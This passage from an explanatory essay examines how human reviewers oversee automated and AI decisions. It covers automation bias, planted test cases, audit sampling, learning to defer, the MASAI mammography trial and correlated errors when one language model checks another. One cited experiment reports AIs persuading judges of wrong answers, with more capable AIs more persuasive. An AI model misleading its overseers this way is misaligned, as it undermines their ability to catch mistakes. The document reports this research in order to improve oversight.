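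Lawmakers have sensible reasons to leave numbers out. A doctor may need 20 seconds to spot a duplicate claim and an hour to judge whether a stroke patient can go home, so no single minimum time would suit both. Reviewers could also meet a minimum by leaving the file open while they did something else. But without numbers, a regulator has to prove after the fact that a review was inadequate, and the insurer holds nearly all the evidence.

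### Do oversight rules make bad systems look safe?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks many such rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies. Some restricted decisions made solely by automated systems, some required that staff keep their discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement.

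Green argues that research shows people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice, override good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. Green also argues that the policies, by assuming people can meet those expectations, give governments a reason to adopt systems that would otherwise look too unreliable or unjust to use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the human who was supposed to catch it.

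He wants an agency to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public should then be able to review the plan before the agency adopts it. His proposal moves the burden of proof from the person harmed to the organisation that wants to use the system, and does not call for software to decide alone.

Green's argument about governments also fits private insurers well. An insurer could comply with the wording of many oversight rules by having a doctor open each file for ten seconds. Its denials would carry a doctor's signature and look more legitimate than openly automated ones, but the patient would be no better off.

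A named reviewer with real authority still protects people, and the same cases provide good evidence of this. An outside doctor who read van Terheyden's records overturned his denial, and a judge overturned Walter's. In Allegheny County, call screeners who could open the underlying records often resisted scores that were too low. These people could see the evidence and were free to disagree, and neither the judge nor the outside doctor worked for the insurer.

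Requiring human review also gives patients something to enforce. The surviving claims against UnitedHealth rest on its statement that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. If its documents had said that an algorithm would decide, the plaintiffs might have had no contract claim left. Green would expect the promise of human review to shield the company, but it is currently the main basis for the patients' case. Whether that case succeeds will depend on what the company's internal documents show.

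Both sides can accept that an untested reviewer is not a safeguard. They differ over what to do when an organisation already uses the software and nobody has shown that its reviewers catch mistakes. Green's approach would suspend the system until someone shows that they do. This is more cautious, but it could delay systems that make fewer mistakes than the staff they assist, and legislators have rarely chosen it.

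A duty of real review can also protect people even if reviewers catch no errors, because review costs money. Cigna expected to save $135 on each claim it refused for the nervous system test. If the law had effectively required a doctor to spend a few hundred dollars' worth of time on every refusal, Cigna would have had a financial reason to keep paying most of those claims, including some for tests that patients did not need.

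## Which changes make human review more reliable?

Green wants organisations to show that their reviewers catch mistakes before relying on those reviewers. Researchers have tested several ways to help reviewers catch more, but most help only a reviewer who already has the case open. Bank of America's 200,000 unassigned alerts would still have been unassigned if its investigators had been better trained, and better training for reviewers would not make the chatbot company's classifier flag a threat that scored 0.79. An organisation has to find out which step is failing before it chooses a remedy.

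### Accountability and training

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check a machine more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

Making professional pilots accountable had no such effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. Wilkins points out that most accountability research is about how people deal with other people, so it is unclear how well the findings apply to automated systems.

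Holding reviewers accountable costs little, but its effect depends on what the employer measures. Cigna sent its doctors scorecards on speed, which is easier to measure than accuracy. An employer that punishes missed threats but not false alarms gives reviewers a reason to escalate almost everything. In the earlier example, the senior colleague could not keep up once reviewers escalated 6% of flags instead of 5%.

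Training is also cheap, and Skitka found that its content matters. In her experiment with individuals and pairs, some students learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned what omission and commission errors are and how to prevent them. This third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the group told they could check and 3.31 in the group told they had to. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference.

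None of the training reduced omission errors. One possible reason is that trained people can be suspicious of a wrong instruction, but an omission gives them nothing to react to.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

A reviewer who records her own judgement before seeing the AI's cannot anchor on it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways to keep people from quickly accepting an AI's advice. Participants chose ingredient swaps to cut the carbohydrates in a meal, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked.

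Participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations with designs that did not show the advice immediately than with those that showed it immediately with an explanation, though they still accepted some. They gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this error most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

Deciding first can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong.

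This matters most when the software is better than the reviewer. In the earlier example, the software was right in 94% of cases and the reviewer in 80%. In 1,000 cases, they disagreed on 188 where the software was right and 48 where she was right. If deciding first made her keep her own answer in an extra 10% of each group, she would prevent about 5 mistakes and add about 19. The change would still be worthwhile if the mistakes she prevented were at least four times as serious as the ones she added.

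Recording a first judgement also shows the organisation which correct answers reviewers gave up, which an agreement rate can't show. However, if a reviewer needs six minutes to reach her own view, the software's recommendation saves her no time.

Another approach is to show reviewers the arguments for each possible answer. In a 2025 test, Recchia and colleagues had half of their 192 participants read a language model's arguments for both answers before questioning it. This made participants more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, but not overall. Since the model was right on three questions in four, a three-point drop in accuracy on those questions would cancel a nine-point improvement on the rest.

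### Confidence ratings and explanations

Reviewers can use confidence ratings to see which recommendations to doubt. Physicians who saw such ratings beside ChatGPT-5.1's advice gained 7.6 points, the most encouraging recent result with a language model.

Suppose the 94% accurate software is 99% accurate on the 80% of cases it rates as certain, and 74% accurate on the rest. In 1,000 cases, it makes 8 mistakes in the first group and 52 in the second. If a reviewer accepts every answer in the first group and decides the second group herself, with her usual 80% accuracy, overall accuracy rises from 94% to about 95%, and she has to read only 200 cases.

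This works only if she is still 80% accurate on cases that are difficult for the software, which may be difficult for her too. The 8 mistakes the software makes with high confidence will also get even less attention than before.

Explanations of an AI's recommendations have a weaker record. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Recchia and colleagues cite experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which an AI tried to persuade a judge of an answer that was wrong half the time. More capable AIs persuaded judges more often, which made the judges less accurate.

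An explanation is most useful when it makes a mistake easy to see, and Jarmak recommends making correctness "cheap to challenge". If software labels a conversation as fiction and highlights the sentence it relied on, a reviewer can check that sentence in seconds. A paragraph about the user's apparent love of storytelling would give her more to read and no quick way to test it.

### Planted test cases

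Airport X-ray screening routinely uses planted tests. In a method called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, then shows the screener whether she caught it.

Planted cases make threats less rare and give reviewers feedback. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback reduced the prevalence effect, while several other remedies failed. The sessions worked because people kept a better criterion when they returned to searching for rare targets without feedback. Feedback on planted threats shows reviewers what they missed, whereas ordinary feedback on rare problems can make them stricter.

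The chatbot company could add one planted threat for every 50 of its 10,089 flags, or about 200. Threats would rise from 0.9% to 2.8% of what reviewers read. The extra cases would take about 20 hours to read, and they would lengthen waits disproportionately in a busy team. By the Erlang C formula, if ten reviewers receive 90 flags an hour, adding planted threats at this rate would raise the average wait from 4 minutes to about 5.3.

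The tests would also measure the recognition rate, though slowly. A reviewer who reads 80 flags a day would see 100 planted threats in about three months. If she caught 80 of them, her true rate would probably be between 72% and 88%.

Reviewers must be unable to tell planted threats from real ones, and the software has to withdraw the planted ones before anyone calls the police. The company could also attach a wrong label to some of them, which would directly test whether reviewers accept the software's mistakes (commission errors). But planted threats can't be used to measure what the classifier misses.

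### Looking for the cases that everyone missed

Organisations usually discover a false positive because the reviewer sees it or the affected person complains. A false negative looks the same as a harmless case, since all it leaves is a closed flag or a conversation nobody read. The organisation can find it only by rechecking cases it treated as harmless, either by reading a sample or by tracing a later harm back to its records.

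The chatbot company can look in four places, shown in the rows below. The first two rows use the rates from the earlier worked example. The last two assume that 8 of the 10 threats the classifier missed are among 20,000 conversations that scored between 0.50 and 0.80.

| Cases | Threats among them | Reading time per threat |
|---|---|---|
| About 5,000 flags that nobody read in time | 45 | 11 hours |
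| About 5,000 flags that a reviewer closed | 9 | 55 hours |
| 20,000 unflagged conversations with fairly high scores | 8 | 250 hours |
| 970,000 other unflagged conversations | 2 | About 48,000 hours |

A company with a backlog of unreviewed flags should probably read those first. Rereading flagged conversations that reviewers have already closed then finds missed threats with far less work than searching unflagged conversations, but it tests only the reviewers. To test the classifier, auditors have to read conversations it did not flag.

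A simple random sample works badly for rare problems. Jarmak gives the example of a set in which 2% of items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains two defects, and missing one lowers the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Auditors can get a steadier estimate by oversampling the kinds of case most likely to contain a problem, then weighting the results to match the real proportions. If the chatbot company reads 5,000 of its 20,000 high-scoring unflagged conversations and finds two threats, it can estimate that the group contains about eight. It should still sample some low-scoring conversations, in case the classifier consistently underrates threats in one dialect.

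Starting from known harms and checking the earlier records avoids most of the reading needed to find reviewers' mistakes. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) collected the earlier mammograms of 429 women whose cancer appeared after a clear screening result. Two experienced radiologists sorted the images into those with no sign of cancer, those with minimal signs and those where the first readers had missed it. This separates mistakes from cancers that nobody could have seen. A company could check its earlier records in the same way after an attack by one of its users, but it would learn only about harms that somebody reported to it.

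### Sending people the cases where they help most

When reviewers' time is fixed, they prevent the most mistakes on the kinds of cases where their accuracy most exceeds the software's. These aren't always the cases the software is least sure about, because people may find those hard too. Suppose the software is right on 60% of sarcastic posts and reviewers on 65%, while on posts in a local dialect the software is right on 75% and reviewers on 95%. If reviewers have time for 100 posts, giving them the sarcastic ones prevents 5 mistakes and giving them the dialect ones prevents 20, even though the software is less sure about sarcasm.

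A "learning to defer" system uses past decisions to estimate which cases people are most likely to improve on the software, and sends them those cases. If some cases take longer to review, it should compare the expected improvement per minute of review.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) added limits on each reviewer's workload in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. Their system predicts how likely each person is to make a mistake on a case, then assigns cases to minimise the total cost of errors. In simulated fraud detection, it reduced that cost by 8.4% on average compared with other methods. Each team's nine fraud analysts were also simulated, so the result doesn't show how real analysts would respond if software regularly chose their cases.

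Such a system's choices about which cases to send for review can also leave its errors uncorrected. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* notes that people review only the content that software sends them, so the software gets no new labels for the rest. If it stops sending dialect posts, no new labels will show that it has started to misjudge them. Sending reviewers a small random sample of cases prevents this, and the sample can also serve as the audit.

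Reviewers may prefer selective review. In workshops that Faas and colleagues ran, participants disliked checking every exam answer but were more positive about looking for the AI's known weaknesses and judging borderline cases. The researchers did not measure whether selective review caught more errors.

### The MASAI trial

Swedish breast screening provides the strongest evidence for changing how people and software share the work. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram (double reading). The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested whether software could decide which mammograms needed a second reader. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

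Between April 2021 and December 2022, a trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. The program also marked suspicious spots on examinations that scored 8 or more, but hid the marks until the radiologist turned them on at the end of her reading, so she first examined the image without knowing where they were. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, the researchers told radiologists to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

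| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers caught at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with only seven more false positives. Most of the extra cancers were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

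Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the trial's final result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. These cancers show what screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI than with standard double reading, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so AI-supported screening qualified as non-inferior, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers.

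Publicity for the trial left out this uncertainty. *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography*, by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, says the software contributed to a 12% reduction. The headline of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* includes the phrase "Fewer missed cancer cases". The AI group did have fewer, about 82 compared with 93, but a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance.

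The fall in interval cancers is also much smaller than the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all 76 would otherwise have appeared within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about as many, but even the favourable end of the confidence interval implies a fall of only about 33. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have appeared later or, in some cases, never caused harm. Finding a cancer years early may save a life, but it leads to needless treatment if the cancer is harmless. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the number of harmless cancers treated.

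The higher share of cancers caught at screening needs the same caution. Finding 76 more cancers at screening would have raised that share from 73.8% to about 78% even if the number of interval cancers had stayed the same.

The radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women in the riskiest 1%, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them, so they did not simply obey the software. Hernström and colleagues did want the score to influence them, by making them more alert with high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms with low-risk ones, which would counteract the prevalence effect. But the trial tested the scores, the marks and the choice of one or two readers as a package, so it is unclear which of them helped.

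The setting was also favourable. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years of screening experience, and the trial used one region's clinics, one make of mammography machine and one AI program.

### What a trial adds to an accuracy figure

A vendor can quickly measure its software's accuracy by running it on old cases with known answers, but this tests the software without the people who will use it. In a trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while physicians who could consult it scored 76% and those who could not scored 74%. A hospital that bought GPT-4 because of its 92% score would have seen less improvement in its physicians' diagnostic reasoning than it expected.

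The choice of cases also affects how AI compares with radiologists. According to *ESR Essentials*, AI did better than radiologists in studies where they read a special set of test images, but about as well when researchers compared it with past readings from ordinary screening.

Old cases with known answers can also leave out the mistakes that matter most. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a mammography program. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. It gave that score to 44.5% of the interval cancers that screening had missed, compared with 45.0% for the older version. A vendor that tested only the first group could claim to have halved the program's misses, even though the new version would be no better at finding the cancers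 that radiologists miss.

MASAI avoided these problems. It measured radiologists and software working together on ordinary patients. Random assignment made the two groups similar, so differences in the women's underlying risk are unlikely to explain the results. Two years of follow-up revealed cancers that both the radiologists and the software had missed.

A trial like MASAI takes time and money. Its final results came out almost five years after the first woman joined, and software companies release new versions much faster than that. The chatbot company could run a cheaper trial by randomly assigning flags to two review methods, but it has no equivalent of a cancer registry from which to learn later which threats were real.

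### A second reviewer

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of problems, and either of them can escalate a case. If their errors are independent, they both miss 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same cases, the second reviewer adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, if m is the share that each misses and r is the correlation between their errors,

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m).

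If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. The second reviewer costs the same in all three cases.

In practice, reviewers' errors overlap. In MASAI's standard group, two radiologists read each image and screening still missed 26% of cancers. If their errors had been independent, each radiologist alone would have missed about half of the cancers. The errors overlap partly because some cancers were not yet visible in the images, so neither radiologist could find them. Germany's programme, which also uses double reading, detected only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

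Two people at the chatbot company who read the same single conversation would also tend to miss the same threats. Letting the second reviewer see the user's earlier conversations would make their errors less similar. Hiding the first reviewer's decision from her would too, because she may otherwise anchor on it.

An AI reviewer may make different mistakes from a person. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, found 4% more cancers when AI replaced one of two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no change to 9% more. The study also found that two radiologists plus AI worked better than two radiologists alone, though the radiologists could not see the AI's result.

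Software trained on a team's past decisions is a poor second reviewer for that team, because it may have learned to miss the same cases. Using one language model to check another has a similar weakness. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

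Double review also takes time away from other cases. The chatbot company's staff can read about half of its flags. These contain 45 threats, of which staff recognise 36. If two people read each flag, the team would get through half as many flags, containing about 22 threats. Even if the two readers' errors were independent and the team recognised nearly all of these threats, it would still find fewer than 36. The company would do better to clear its backlog first and then give a second reader only to the riskiest cases, as MASAI did.

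Someone must also settle disagreements. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that German screening may need a consensus conference after two radiologists read the images, and that screening programmes are already short of radiologists.

### Four figures to publish

Laws on human oversight set few numerical standards, so outsiders depend on what an operator chooses to disclose. They could learn most of what they need from four figures.

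Publishing the age of the oldest waiting case would reveal a neglected case that an average wait can hide. An operator can lower that age by closing old cases unread, so it should also publish how many it closed that way.

The operator should calculate the share of flags read in time out of all flags that arrived. If the chatbot company reads half of its flags within an hour and never opens the others, it could claim that staff read 100% of reviewed cases in time, although they read only 50% of all flags in time. The operator also has to state the deadline, which should depend on how quickly the harm could happen.

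Override accuracy is the share of overrides that proved correct, judged by later events or by people who don't know what the first reviewer decided. It should be reported alongside the share of the software's mistakes that reviewers corrected. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the reviewer overrode the software 50 times and was right 30 times, which gives an override accuracy of 60%. But the software made 60 mistakes, so she corrected only half. A reviewer who overrode it once, correctly, would have an override accuracy of 100% but leave 59 mistakes in place.

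Finally, the operator should publish how many missed cases its audits found, separately for closed flags and unflagged cases, along with how many of each the auditors read and how they chose them. If the chatbot company's auditors read 3,000 unflagged conversations at random and find no threats, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 at the 95% confidence level, or about 990 missed threats among all unflagged conversations.
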